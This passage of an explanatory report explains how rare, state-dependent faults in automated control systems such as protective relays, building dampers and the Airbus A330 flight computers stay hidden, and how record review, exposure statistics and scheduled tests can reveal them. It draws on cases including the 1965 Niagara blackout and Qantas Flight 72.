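# Detecting rare, state-dependent faults in deployed automated control systems

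## What rare, state-dependent faults are and how long they stay hidden

An automated control system keeps a physical process behaving as intended without a person continuously adjusting it. Examples include household thermostats, aircraft autopilots and the devices that disconnect damaged power lines. Some of these systems have a defect that causes harm only under conditions they rarely meet, so they can appear to work normally for years. Engineers look for such defects mainly by reading stored operating records (manual review), running a function on purpose to see whether it still works (a scheduled test), or installing an automatic check that monitors live data and notifies someone (a real-time alarm). How well these methods work depends heavily on how often the system meets the conditions under which the defect can cause harm, and how often the defect shows when it does.

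### The control loop, its states and its faults

Every automated control system runs a loop. Sensors measure something about the process. A controller, the device or program that reads the sensors, calculates what to do, and actuators such as valves, motors or circuit breakers carry it out. The process responds, the sensors measure the response, and the loop repeats. In a car on cruise control, the sensor reads road speed, the controller compares it with the speed the driver chose, and the throttle opens or closes slightly.

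The same control loop can behave differently as conditions change. Cruise control makes small throttle corrections on a flat road, but on a long descent it may have to fully close the throttle and use the brakes, which involves other parts and other code. An operating state is a set of conditions (load, weather, mode, recent history) under which the system behaves in one recognisable way. Many systems spend nearly all their time in a few states and enter the others briefly or never.

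A fault is a defect in a component, a setting or a program that can make the system act wrongly. A failure is the wrong or missing action that the fault produces. The difference matters because a fault can be present in a system for ten years before it produces a failure that lasts a tenth of a second. A state-dependent fault produces failures only in particular operating states.

The outside-air damper of an office building is a set of motorised blades that controls how much outdoor air the ventilation system draws in. In hot or cold weather the controller holds the damper near its minimum opening, because the plant would have to cool or heat any extra air. In mild weather it opens the damper wide so that outdoor air cools the building without refrigeration. If the blades jam at the minimum, the jam makes no difference all winter, because the controller would hold them there anyway. When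 a mild week arrives in April, the controller commands the damper to open, the blades don't move, and the refrigeration plant starts up to cover the shortfall. The occupants stay comfortable and the electricity bill rises slightly. The jam is the fault, and the damper not opening on command is the failure. Each mild spell is an exposure, meaning an occasion when the system is in a state where the fault could show.

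A protective relay is a device that measures current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a short circuit. Suppose an engineer sets its reach too long, so that it responds to short circuits on the next line along as well as on its own. While the grid is healthy the setting makes no difference. When lightning strikes the neighbouring line, two lines go out of service where one should have, at a moment when the grid can ill afford to lose the extra one. (Power engineers call the short circuit itself a "fault". To avoid confusion, "short circuit" is the term here, and "fault" always means a defect in the control system.)

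### Hidden failures in relays

Power engineers have studied defects like the over-long reach for three decades as "hidden failures", though this report calls them faults. The concept goes back to Surachet Tamronglak's thesis at Virginia Tech, *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (1994). Tamronglak reviewed the annual disturbance reports of the North American Electric Reliability Council and concluded that the most troublesome relay defects were those that could stay hidden until an abnormal state of the grid exposed them. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (1996) reports that relays had some involvement in 75% of the major disturbances reported from 1984 to 1988. That count is loose, because "involved in one way or another" could cover relays that operated correctly.

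Tamronglak's definition covered permanent defects that make a relay wrongly disconnect equipment as a direct consequence of another switching event. Elizondo de la Garza (2000), in *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems and its Impact on Power System Wide-area Disturbances*, widened it to include every component of the protection system, even cables and connectors, and relays that fail to act when they should. He also explained how wiring determines whether a defect stays hidden.

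A common type of line relay covers three zones. Zone 1 lies within the relay's own line, and a short circuit there trips the breaker at once. Zones 2 and 3 extend into neighbouring lines as a backup, and there the relay trips only after a timer runs out, which gives the neighbour's own relay time to act. The zone 3 path therefore has two contacts in series. One closes when the relay detects a distant short circuit and the other when the timer finishes, and the breaker opens only if both are closed. If the timer contact sticks shut, nothing happens at first because the detecting contact is still open. When a short circuit occurs on a neighbouring line, perhaps months later, the detecting contact closes and the relay instantly disconnects its own healthy line. If the zone 1 contact sticks shut, the line trips immediately and the maintenance crew inspects the relay that week.

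A defect stays hidden when some further condition has to hold before it can change the output, and the rarer that condition, the longer the defect stays hidden. Design choices can shorten that time. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) describes two schemes in which the relays at either end of a line exchange signals so that neither trips for a short circuit elsewhere. In the blocking scheme, a relay transmits only when it detects an outside short circuit, to stop the far relay from tripping. A dead channel looks the same as an idle one, so nobody learns of it until the line trips wrongly. The unblocking scheme keeps a continuous tone on the channel, so a dead channel is obvious immediately. Utilities still have a reason to accept the blocking scheme, because its relays can disconnect the line for a short circuit on the line itself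 even when the channel is dead.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Review and prospect of hidden failure*, report a similar classification of relay defects. A relay measures and samples continuously, but it runs its comparison logic and tripping output only once certain starting conditions hold. A defect in measurement or sampling is a static hidden failure. A defect in the comparison logic or tripping output is a dynamic hidden failure, and the relay does not run the defective part between disturbances.

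Whether an event triggers a hidden failure also depends on where the event occurs. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies* introduced the region of vulnerability, the area of the grid within which an event will trigger a given hidden failure. According to Barnes and colleagues, this region usually extends no further than the adjacent lines and substations, so the number of exposures of an over-reaching relay is roughly the number of short circuits on those lines and substations.

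The best-known blackout caused by a relay setting that was harmless until conditions changed is probably that of 9 November 1965, which affected some 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The Federal Power Commission (1965) traced it to one backup relay at the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 power station at Niagara. In January 1963 the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had modified the backup relays on the five lines running north from Beck towards Toronto to trip at about 375 megawatts, although each line could carry considerably more. The setting had to be low so that the relays could detect short circuits far away, beyond the next switching point. It did no harm in 1963 because the flows were much lower than 375 megawatts.

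The flows then rose as emergency outages at a new steam plant led Ontario to import more power from the United States and the winter peak approached. On the day of the blackout, the average flow on one line had reached 356 megawatts. At 5:16 p.m., an ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to the relay's setting. The relay opened the line, the load shifted to the other four, and those tripped one after another in about two and a half seconds. According to Ontario Hydro's officials, the system's operators had not known that the relay would trip at that level.

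It is debatable whether the setting was wrong in 1963, but it plainly was by late 1965, even though nobody had changed it. An unchanged setting can become a fault because the grid around it changes. Zhao and colleagues point out that settings left alone for a long time may no longer fit the way the grid runs.

Recent field data show how strongly setting faults depend on the state of the grid. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees the reliability of the western North American grid, published its *2024 Misoperations Report* in 2025. A misoperation is a case in which protective equipment trips unnecessarily, trips too slowly, or fails to trip. Utilities reported 214 of them for 2024. Wrong settings, logic errors and design errors caused 104, of which 78 happened during a short circuit on the grid. Broken or malfunctioning relays caused 30, of which only 5 happened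 during a short circuit. The other 25 disconnected something when nothing was wrong.

Short circuits are present for a tiny fraction of the year, so a cause that produces three quarters of its failures during that time is strongly state-dependent. The figures probably understate this dependence, because they omit wrong settings that have not yet been exposed to the disturbance that would make them cause a failure. A relay's self-test (a check that the device runs on its own components) is little help in finding these settings, because a relay with a wrong setting is still working as configured. Barnes and colleagues point out that such checks cannot establish whether the settings are valid.

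The share of misoperations due to incorrect settings varies by region. In the western grid, incorrect settings alone accounted for 88 of the 214 misoperations, or 41%. In the same year, ReliabilityFirst, the counterpart body for part of the eastern United States, counted 133 misoperations, of which 29 were due to relay failures and 23 to incorrect settings.

### Faults in one unit and faults in every unit

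A component fault, such as a jammed damper or a stuck contact, arises in a single unit. A design fault is part of the drawings, the program or the standard settings, so every unit built from them has it from the day it enters service. Operators can therefore learn about a design fault from failures at other sites that run the same program, but checking dampers elsewhere does not show whether their own has jammed.

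A software fault that contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how hard a design fault can be to find. That afternoon, the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without any indication that it had failed. The operators kept trusting their screens while three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, and they discounted phone calls warning them that conditions were getting worse. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the search for the cause. GE Energy, which had made the system, needed about eight weeks to find the fault among roughly a million lines of code. Two processes had gained write access to the same data structure at the same moment, and the resulting corruption had sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds, and to reproduce it in the laboratory,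 the engineers had to insert delays into the code while feeding it alarms.

GE Energy's Mike Unum told The Register that the product had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug, and that he doubted more testing would have revealed it. The company sent a patch to every customer, more than 100 utilities around the world. FirstEnergy's backup server took over when the main one failed, then failed too. A backup offers little protection against a design fault if it runs the same program on the same inputs.

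One response is to buy the spare from a different manufacturer, as many utilities used to do with their relays. Barnes and colleagues favor using the same manufacturer, and the industry is moving that way. Relays from different makers often contain parts from the same vendors, so their failures are less independent than they look. Engineers also make more setting errors when they have to configure two different products. Giving up some independence to reduce those errors looks sensible on WECC's figures, in which wrong settings outnumber relay failures by almost three to one, but the case is less clear on ReliabilityFirst's figures.

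Wrong settings are not always clearly component faults or design faults. If a technician types a wrong number into one relay, only that relay has the fault. WECC recommends standard settings templates to reduce such errors, and they probably do, but a mistake in a template then goes into every relay configured from it.

The controllers described so far all follow rules that an engineer wrote down. A learned controller instead uses a mapping from observations to actions that its developers fitted, wholly or partly, to data. Examples include a steering program trained on recordings of human drivers and a robot arm trained by trial and error. Roboticists usually call the trained mapping a policy. A fault in a learned controller is a set of situations in which the fitted mapping gives a bad action. It is a design fault because every vehicle or robot that runs the same mapping shares it. But no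 threshold in a settings file marks where those situations begin, which makes it harder to draw up the list of states described next.

### Listing the states and counting the visits

To estimate how long a fault could stay hidden, an engineer needs a list of operating states and some idea of how often the system enters each one.

The list starts with the variables that change what the controller does. For a conventional controller, the best source is its program and settings, because behaviour changes at every threshold, timer and mode switch. For the damper, the variables might be outdoor temperature, whether the building is occupied, and whether the fire panel has put the ventilation into smoke mode. For the relay, they would include the power flow on the line, where a short circuit is, whether the communication channel works, and which neighbouring lines are out of service.

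The engineer then divides the range of each variable into bands, and should set the boundaries where the behaviour changes, even if those values are not round numbers. If the damper controller switches to outdoor air below 18 °C, a boundary at 18 °C separates two behaviours that a band from 15 to 20 °C would combine.

The engineer then counts visits to each state in past records. A visit is an unbroken stretch of time in one state. If the outdoor temperature hovers around 18 °C for an afternoon, it may cross the threshold forty times. Those crossings shouldn't count as forty exposures, so the engineer needs a rule for merging visits that are only minutes apart. Counting hours instead of visits doesn't suit a fault like the jam, because if the damper fails to open at nine in the morning, the next six hours add no new exposure.

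Finally, the engineer marks the combinations that do not appear in the records. There will be many, because five variables with four bands each make 1,024 combinations, and most of the 8,760 hours in a year fall into a few familiar states. The engineer can remove the combinations that are physically impossible. The rest could happen but have not yet, and they deserve the most attention because operating experience provides no evidence about them.

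The Beck relays show why such a list is useful. Someone making one in 1963 would have included power flow as a variable and divided its range at 375 megawatts, where the relay's behaviour changes. The records would have shown no flows above that level, so the list would have marked the state that later blacked out the northeast as possible but never seen. A new count two years later would have shown the flow approaching that level. A system's exposure can change with load, climate or use, which makes old counts outdated.

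### The chance of seeing a fault

Suppose a fault is present, and let p be the chance that it produces a visible failure on any one visit to the state in question. The chance that it stays out of sight on that visit is 1 − p. If the visits are independent of one another, the chance that it stays out of sight on all of n visits is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is whatever remains:

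1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system enters a state 10 times a year and a fault shows on each visit with probability p = 0.1, the chance that nobody has seen the fault is about 5.2% after 28 visits (0.9^28) and about 4.7% after 29 (0.9^29). It therefore takes 29 visits, or 2.9 years, to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

Pooling the records of 100 units that share the fault gives 1,000 visits a year, so the fleet reaches 29 visits in about 11 days. This works only for a design fault, because records from the other 99 units do not help detect a jammed damper in one unit any sooner.

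The waiting time grows quickly as p falls, as the same calculation shows for other values, still with 10 visits per unit per year:

| Chance of showing on one visit | Visits needed for a 95% chance | One unit | 100 units sharing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 6 months | 2 days |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.9 years | 11 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 years | 109 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 years | 3 years |

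A single machine in ordinary operation will probably be scrapped before it reveals a fault from the lower half of the table. The obvious remedy is more exposures to the triggering state, and a scheduled test creates one deliberately.

The same formula also works backwards. Suppose the system has visited the state n times and nobody has seen a failure. How large could p still be? Set the chance of such a clean record equal to 5%, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. That leaves np ≈ 3, or

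p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who might conclude from a short run of good results that an operation has no complications, and gives it as valid for n above 30. With 300 clean visits, p is below about 1% at 95% confidence. With only 10, the rule gives a bound of 30%, which is slightly more cautious than the exact 26%. A version of the rule also applies to listed states with no recorded visits: if the records span T years, the system enters such a state less than about 3/T times a year, at the same confidence, so three years without a visit are compatible with one visit a year.

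*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that "95% confidence" in the classical sense means that if p were worse than the bound, a record this clean would turn up no more than 5% of the time. People easily misread it as a 95% probability that p lies below the bound. To claim that probability, one has to judge how likely the various values of p were before the visits began, then update that judgement with the clean record. Two engineers who start from different judgements can reach different degrees of confidence from the same record.

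If each of GE Energy's three million hours counts as one exposure, the rule puts the failure rate below about one per million hours. But 100 control rooms running around the clock accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so a rate just under that bound would still mean nearly one failure a year among them. Hours are also a poor unit of exposure for this bug, which could appear only when alarms happened to coincide within milliseconds. It could not appear in quiet hours, so the three million hours may have contained very few real exposures.

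### Where the formula breaks down

The multiplication in (1 − p)^n is valid only if the visits are independent. Salako and Zhao consider that assumption reasonable when visits are rare and conditions reset between them. Lightning strikes that hit a line months apart are probably close to independent. But if a damper's linkage binds only when the air is damp, ten mild mornings in one dry fortnight are hardly more informative than one.

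Salako and Zhao work with a simple model of such clustering. Keep p as the overall chance that a visit brings a failure, and let λ be the chance that a visit brings a failure given that the previous visit did. For the overall frequency to remain p, a visit that follows a clean one must fail with probability (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). The chance of n clean visits in a row is then

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n − 1)

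If λ equals p, earlier visits don't affect later ones and the expression reduces to (1 − p)^n. If p is still 0.1 but λ is 0.8, failures come in runs, and the visit after a clean one has only about 1 chance in 45 of failing. The number of visits needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault rises from 29 to 130, and the wait for a single unit rises from 2.9 years to 13. If λ is 1, conditions never change, and the chance of seeing nothing stays at 90% however long anyone waits. Dependence can also reduce the number of visits slightly, to 26 if a failure never directly follows another.

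Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that the assumption makes almost no difference in some of the scenarios it analyses but has an effect too large to ignore in others. Working out which case applies seems to require considering what makes the fault show and how long that cause persists.

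Dependence is a particular concern for the 11-day figure because units in a fleet often share their circumstances. If 100 buildings are in the same city, 11 days in January may include no mild weather. Eleven days in April may include a couple of hundred visits, far more than the 29 exposures needed, but all in the same weather. If the fault depends on humidity, those visits could be equivalent to roughly one or two independent exposures.

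The formula also goes wrong when the list of states is too coarse. Suppose an engineer treats "short circuit on a neighbouring line" as one state, with p = 0.1, but half the relays of this type protect lines so short that the fault can never show, and in the other half it shows on 1 visit in 5. The average is still 0.1, but if you pick one relay at random and watch it through 29 visits, the chance of seeing nothing is about 50%, while the formula gives 5%. Nearly all of that 50% comes from relays that could never have shown the fault, and a clean record from one of them is no evidence that the other kind is safe. Splitting the state by line length would fix this, but splitting by every variable would leave too few visits in each state. A thousand visits spread over a thousand states leave one visit in each, and the rule of three gives no useful bound for n = 1. Engineers have to judge which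 variables could plausibly affect the fault and decide where to stop splitting.

All of this assumes that somebody notices a failure when it happens. Medicine has the same problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how many patients were followed, for how long, and how thorough the detection methods were. The formula accounts for the number of patients, but thoroughness has to enter through p, which is the chance that the fault produces a failure multiplied by the chance that the failure leaves a trace somebody reads. If a fault causes a failure on 1 visit in 10 and people notice 1 failure in 10, the effective p is 0.01, and the wait for a single unit is 30 years.

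The jammed damper is a severe example of this. It fails on every mild day, so by the formula, anyone should catch it on the first such day. But the refrigeration plant supplies the missing cooling and the rooms stay cool, so nobody has a reason to complain.

Important power lines often have two sets of protective equipment, which can hide a defect in one of them. If one set clears a short circuit, the event can be recorded as a correct operation even if the other set never responded. WECC therefore advises utilities to check how both sets behaved in every operation, including successful ones, because a defect missed this time may cause a misoperation later under different conditions.

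## Reviewing operating records by hand

A jammed damper shows up in the building's stored data even if no occupant notices it. The control system logs the command to open, the outdoor temperature and the refrigeration plant's power draw, and comparing the three for a mild April morning reveals that something is wrong. Manual review, whether scheduled or after an event, needs little new equipment and doesn't disturb the process. But the evidence usually lies among thousands of hours of normal operation, so finding it depends heavily on how the reviewer divides up the records.

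### Sorting the records before averaging them

An engineer first chooses a period and a sampling rate. The period has to include enough visits to the states of interest, which usually means a full year for anything that depends on the weather. The readings also have to be close enough together to catch a failure. If a failure lasts d minutes and the log stores one reading every T minutes, with T longer than d, the chance that a reading falls within the failure is d/T. A damper that sticks for ten minutes has a one in six chance of appearing in an hourly log.

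The engineer then sorts the readings by operating state before averaging them. Suppose two office buildings of the same design are in a hot climate, where the weather is mild for only 175 working hours a year, or 2% of the year. Building A's outside-air damper has jammed at its minimum opening, and building B's works. The figures below are invented, and the last two columns give each cooling system's average power in kilowatts.

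| Operating state | Hours in the year | Building A (jammed damper) | Building B (working damper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoccupied | 5,600 | 10 | 10 |
| Occupied, hot weather | 2,400 | 120 | 124 |
| Occupied, cold weather | 585 | 15 | 15 |
| Occupied, mild weather | 175 | 60 | 10 |
| All hours | 8,760 | 41.5 | 41.6 |

Over the year, building A appears to use slightly less power than building B. The jam wastes 50 kW for 175 hours, or 8,750 kilowatt-hours, an average of only 1 kW over the year. Building B's cooling system works about 3% harder in hot weather, perhaps because the building houses more computers, and that is enough to offset the waste. In mild weather, however, building A draws six times as much power as building B.

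Sorting helps only if the boundaries are in the right places. If the engineer had put the hot and mild hours into a single "warm" band, both buildings would have averaged 116 kW in it, and the jam would again have gone unnoticed.

The engineer next compares the figures for each state with the design intent and with similar units. Refrigeration is designed to be off in mild weather, so 60 kW is suspicious even without a second building for comparison. Comparing with Building B can reveal a component fault such as the jam, but not a design fault, which both buildings would share.

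Near-failures are also worth looking for. These are cases in which the system only narrowly did its job, or did it only because a second device compensated for the first. At Niagara in 1965, the power flow just below the relay's setting was a near-failure until the relay tripped. Near-failures usually outnumber failures, so they give a reviewer more cases to examine.

Finally, someone has to confirm the fault on site. Building A's 60 kW could also come from a miscalibrated power meter or an override a technician forgot to remove. Commanding the damper to open and watching the blades should settle the question.

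### Reading relay event reports

Power engineers do much of their review after events instead of at fixed intervals. When a disturbance occurs, a digital relay stores an event report. The report often contains the currents and voltages before and during the short circuit, the state of the relay's input and output contacts throughout, the settings, and which of the relay's detection functions operated (Kumm, Schweitzer and Hou, 1994, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Self-Tests and Other Monitoring Means in Protective Relays*).

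An engineer reading a protective relay's operating record might first compare the currents and voltages with those from another instrument on the same line. A missing or distorted signal suggests bad wiring or a defective input. If the trip contact closed, the current should fall to zero shortly afterwards. If it didn't, the breaker or the wiring to it needs attention. The engineer then checks whether the right detection functions operated, given the settings and the location of the short circuit.

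Much of this is beyond a relay's self-tests. According to Gao, Thorp and Hou (2013), in *Case Studies*, self-tests detect only around 80% of component failures because they leave out the input and output contacts and part of the circuitry that measures current and voltage. An event report contains evidence about those parts, and about the settings, which self-tests cannot assess.

An operating record can also contain a near-failure. Suppose a relay's zone 2 reaches too far into the neighbouring lines, so it detects a short circuit beyond its intended reach and starts its timer. The neighbouring line's own relay clears the short circuit in about a twelfth of a second, the timer resets, and nothing trips wrongly. If the relay stores a report whenever a detection function operates, and not only when it trips, the engineer can see that zone 2 responded wrongly and correct the setting before a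 slower clearance leads to a wrong trip. Gao and colleagues point out that digital relays tend to be black boxes compared with older mechanical ones, whose workings engineers could observe more directly. Intermediate signals from digital relays, such as the start of that timer, partly make up for this.

Kumm and colleagues, who worked for a relay manufacturer, prefer reading event reports to routine testing because, they argue, a real short circuit is a true test of the relay, unlike a simulated one. They recommend reading the reports as soon as possible after each event. This mainly requires an engineer's time, since the line stays in service and the relay is not taken apart.

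However, a relay that encounters few short circuits produces few reports. Kumm and colleagues assume two short circuits a year on a line in most of their calculations, and many relays will encounter fewer. They recommend deliberately operating the output contacts of those relays. Even a clean report covers only the parts that the event exercised, so a report of a short circuit in zone 1 doesn't show whether the zone 3 timer works.

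### Retro-commissioning

Commissioning is the process of checking that a building's systems work as the designers intended and the owner requires. Engineers traditionally do it when a building is new. Retro-commissioning applies it to a building that has been in use for some time, when settings have drifted and staff have added overrides and forgotten the reasons for them.

Kelsey and Cohen, in *Artificial Neural Networks vs. Grey Matter* (2012), divide the work into four phases:

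1. In the investigation, engineers survey the plant, collect stored data from the control system, and attach portable loggers where it doesn't record what they need. They also read the construction drawings, past measurements of air and water flow, and the maintenance practices. They then list the deficiencies, with an estimate of what each one wastes and what it would cost to fix.
2. In the implementation phase, the owner has the chosen repairs made and tracks their cost.
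3. In the verification phase, the engineers check that the repairs work and report the savings.
4. In the training phase, they teach the building's staff the new control sequences, so that the improvements last.

Kelsey and Cohen's engineers investigated a four-storey office building in Silicon Valley with two boilers and a generator whose waste heat also warmed the building. The control program was supposed to lock out the boilers when the outside temperature was above 65 °F (18 °C), but someone had overridden that rule, a fault that has no effect on cold days. Someone had also disabled the function that adjusted the water temperature to demand, so the system supplied water at 180 °F during working hours instead of the 140 to 160 °F specified in the design. With the water that hot, the building used less of the generator's waste heat. Because no valves isolated the idle boilers, hot water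 kept flowing through them and lost heat to the air in their combustion chambers.

Comparing the records with the design intent would not have caught every fault. In this building and a second one nearby, an exhaust fan started whenever the outside-air damper was more than 20% open, even when indoor air pressure was too low to need it. The fan was following the manufacturer's control sequence exactly. Kelsey and Cohen suggest that a building engineer who investigated might well have concluded that nothing was wrong.

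*Building Commissioning Costs and Savings Across Three Decades* (Crowe, Mills and colleagues, 2020) has the best cost figures, covering 1,037 projects completed in existing North American buildings between 1984 and 2018. The median cost was $2.84 per square metre of floor area in 2017 dollars, and the middle half of projects cost between $1.60 and $6.03. These figures include the outside engineers' fees and the repairs. For a building of about 16,700 square metres, the median size in the collection, the median cost works out to roughly $47,500.

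Small buildings cost more per square metre to investigate. The middle half of projects in buildings under 5,000 square metres cost $4.58 to $12.23 per square metre, against $0.95 to $2.23 in buildings over 40,000. Some of the work, such as reading the drawings and learning the control program, probably doesn't shrink much with the size of the building.

The median project saved 6.4% of the building's energy use and paid for itself in 1.7 years; the middle half took between 0.8 and 3.5 years. Savings varied with who arranged the work. Ordinary projects under electric and gas utilities' efficiency programmes saved a median of 5%. Utility projects that added meters and diagnostic software saved 9%, but they cost $15.57 per square metre. Projects that owners arranged directly with engineers saved 14%.

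That last figure is less certain than the others. Utilities review the savings calculations in their programmes, but scrutiny of other projects varies, and owners who arrange the work themselves may start with worse buildings. The sample also relies heavily on two utilities, one in Illinois and one in British Columbia. They supplied 82% of the projects that Crowe and colleagues added in 2018, and their projects make up more than half of the whole collection. However, both utilities supplied every project from a set period rather than only their successes.

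For rare faults, the more serious limitation is that the study measures energy. Crowe and colleagues classified 3,695 fixes from two utility programmes and found that 95% were changes to schedules, setpoints, control sequences and similar adjustments. Many of these correct problems that waste energy for long stretches of the year. The jam in building A wastes 8,750 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $1,050 at an assumed 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nobody would spend $47,500 to find it, although engineers already on site might look for it. Correcting a fault in the mode that clears smoke during a fire saves no energy, so engineers who rank findings by payback have no reason to look for one.

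### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down while cruising at 37,000 feet. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were hurt. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) spent three years establishing the cause. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains in detail how investigators used stored records to find a design fault.

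The A330 has three units that send flight data to its computers, including the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The wing stalls if this angle grows too large, so the flight control computers push the nose down when they receive a high value. Two minutes before the upset, one unit began mixing brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes, into its data. The true angle was about 2°, but many of the spikes were 50.6°.

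The computers had a defence against this. They normally used the average of the first two units' values and checked it against the third. (They did not use the middle value of the three because two of the sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would be wrong too.) When either of the first two values differed too much from the middle one, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, they accepted the next average after the 1.2 seconds without checking whether it was plausible.

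This method handled a single spike, a sudden lasting jump, a steady drift, and even several spikes within the 1.2 seconds. It failed if one spike lasted less than a second and another was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers then accepted the second spike as valid, averaged its value of 50.6° with the correct 2.3°, and acted on an angle of about 26°. Two protective functions together moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10° nose-down.

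Every A330 and A340 shared this program design, and the first of them was certified in 1992. According to the ATSB, the two types had flown more than 28 million hours without another upset of this kind. Few of those hours included the spikes that could trigger the fault, though. Investigators know of only three occasions, in 128 million hours of operation, when a unit of this model produced such spikes, and one of the three led to a failure. On the last occasion, the crew followed a new procedure and shut off the faulty air data within 28 seconds.

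The stored data did not contain the whole sequence. The flight data recorder kept about 1,100 quantities, but not the computers' pitch commands. It stored the angle of attack once a second, although the unit sent 16 values a second. Still, it recorded a spike in that angle in the second before each pitch-down. The data also showed that the autopilot was off, that the air was smooth, and that the captain had pulled back on his control stick only after the nose began to drop.

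Qantas had also installed a second recorder for routine monitoring. The main recorder switched to a different unit's data when the faulty unit marked its own values as invalid, but the second recorder mostly did not. Spikes in airspeed and other air data appeared on both recorders, so the faulty unit must have been sending them as valid.

Airbus filled the remaining gaps with its engineering simulator. The recorded elevator movements alone reproduced the aircraft's motion, which ruled out turbulence. The pilots' control inputs could not explain those elevator movements, but two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could, if the second continued for about 0.4 seconds after the holding period ended. Reproducing the second pitch-down took at least four spikes. Having more spike timings to adjust makes it easier to fit the data, so the match for the first pitch-down is probably the stronger evidence.

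The ATSB and Qantas searched the maintenance records of the airline's A330 fleet and found one earlier case. On 12 September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft had behaved in the same way, and the crew had reported a stream of changing warnings. Technicians tested the unit using the manufacturer's procedure, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service. The aircraft and unit manufacturers told investigators that they would probably never hear of such an event if the ground test found nothing.

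The maintenance records had therefore contained a report of a near-failure for two years. Someone who read it in 2006 might not have found the 1.2-second flaw, because the flight controls had worked normally that day, but could have asked what the flight computers would do with repeated spikes. The case also shows that a fault can be hard to confirm on site, since this one disappeared whenever someone switched the unit off and on again. Investigators never established what triggered the spikes.

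The flaw in the flight computers was easier to remove. According to the ATSB's record of the repair, *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus revised the program to drop the 1.2-second holding period, and all of Qantas's A330s had the new version by November 2009.

### What the records leave out

Reviewing records provides no direct evidence about a state that the system has never entered. No case of these spikes was known before September 2006, so nobody could have learned from earlier flight records how the computers would handle them.

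Other evidence is missing because nobody logged or examined the signal. In Kelsey and Cohen's two buildings, software analysing the same data as the engineers found faults in the boxes that regulate airflow to each area. Engineers usually check only a sample of these boxes. Reviewers can also miss a fault if they rely on the device's own log. The faulty unit on Flight 72 had stored no fault messages from the flight, although several other systems had logged problems with its data.

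Slow sampling can miss short failures. By the d/T rule, a recorder that takes one reading a second has a 40% chance of catching a spike that lasts 0.4 seconds. If a spike affects only one of the 16 values sent each second, the chance is about 6%. Recorders can also store readings incorrectly. Qantas's second recorder could not represent angles above 45° and logged them about 45° too low, so a spike of 50.6° appeared as 5.8°, which is much easier to overlook.

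Waiting for the next review also delays detection. Suppose a damper jams in November, but the first evidence appears in April, when the weather turns mild. Engineers who review the year's data every January would find the jam nine months after that. Moving the review to May would cut the delay to about a month, so it makes sense to schedule reviews soon after the season that brings the rare state.

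A long wait can also destroy evidence, because many recorders overwrite their oldest data. The main recorder on Flight 72 held about 217 hours of operation, and the cockpit voice recorder held two hours. When investigators looked into the 2006 flight, they had only the crew's description and an automatic summary of fault messages, timed only to the nearest minute.

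## Running scheduled tests

A scheduled test, also called a proof test, creates an exposure on purpose, so it can reach states that don't appear in the operating records. The tester puts the system, or a simulated input to it, into a chosen state, demands the function, and compares the response with a criterion written down beforehand, such as "fully open within two minutes". For example, an engineer who suspects building A's damper in January can test it without waiting for April. She can override the outdoor temperature reading so that the controller receives 12 °C, wait for the command to open, and look at the blades.

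### Designing the test

A lenient criterion lets a weak component pass. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) alerted reactor operators to this problem in *Use of Nonconservative Acceptance Criteria in Safety-Related Pump Surveillance Tests* (1997).

A test can also miss a fault when its pass criterion is exact. If a technician had tested the Beck relay in October 1965 by simulating a flow of 375 megawatts, the relay would have tripped as set and passed. To find the fault, the technician would have needed a criterion based on the power the line had to carry by then. Zimmerman's *SEL Recommendations on Periodic Maintenance Testing of Protective Relays* advises utilities not to recheck settings in periodic tests, because engineers verify them at installation and the settings do not change afterward. But the grid does change, so someone still has to review whether the settings suit it.

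The tester then chooses between real and injected signals. The temperature override tests the controller, the motor and the blades, but not the temperature sensor. If the sensor reads ten degrees too high, the controller will keep the damper nearly shut on mild days even after a successful test. Warming the sensor itself to 12 °C would test the whole chain. For relays, Zimmerman, who works for a manufacturer, suggests injecting known currents and voltages, switching on the inputs and pulsing the output contacts, because self-tests don't cover those parts. A real short circuit would be a more thorough test, but few utilities would put one on a working line. Injected signals can imitate states too dangerous to produce for real, and the same danger is a reason to test learned controllers in simulation.

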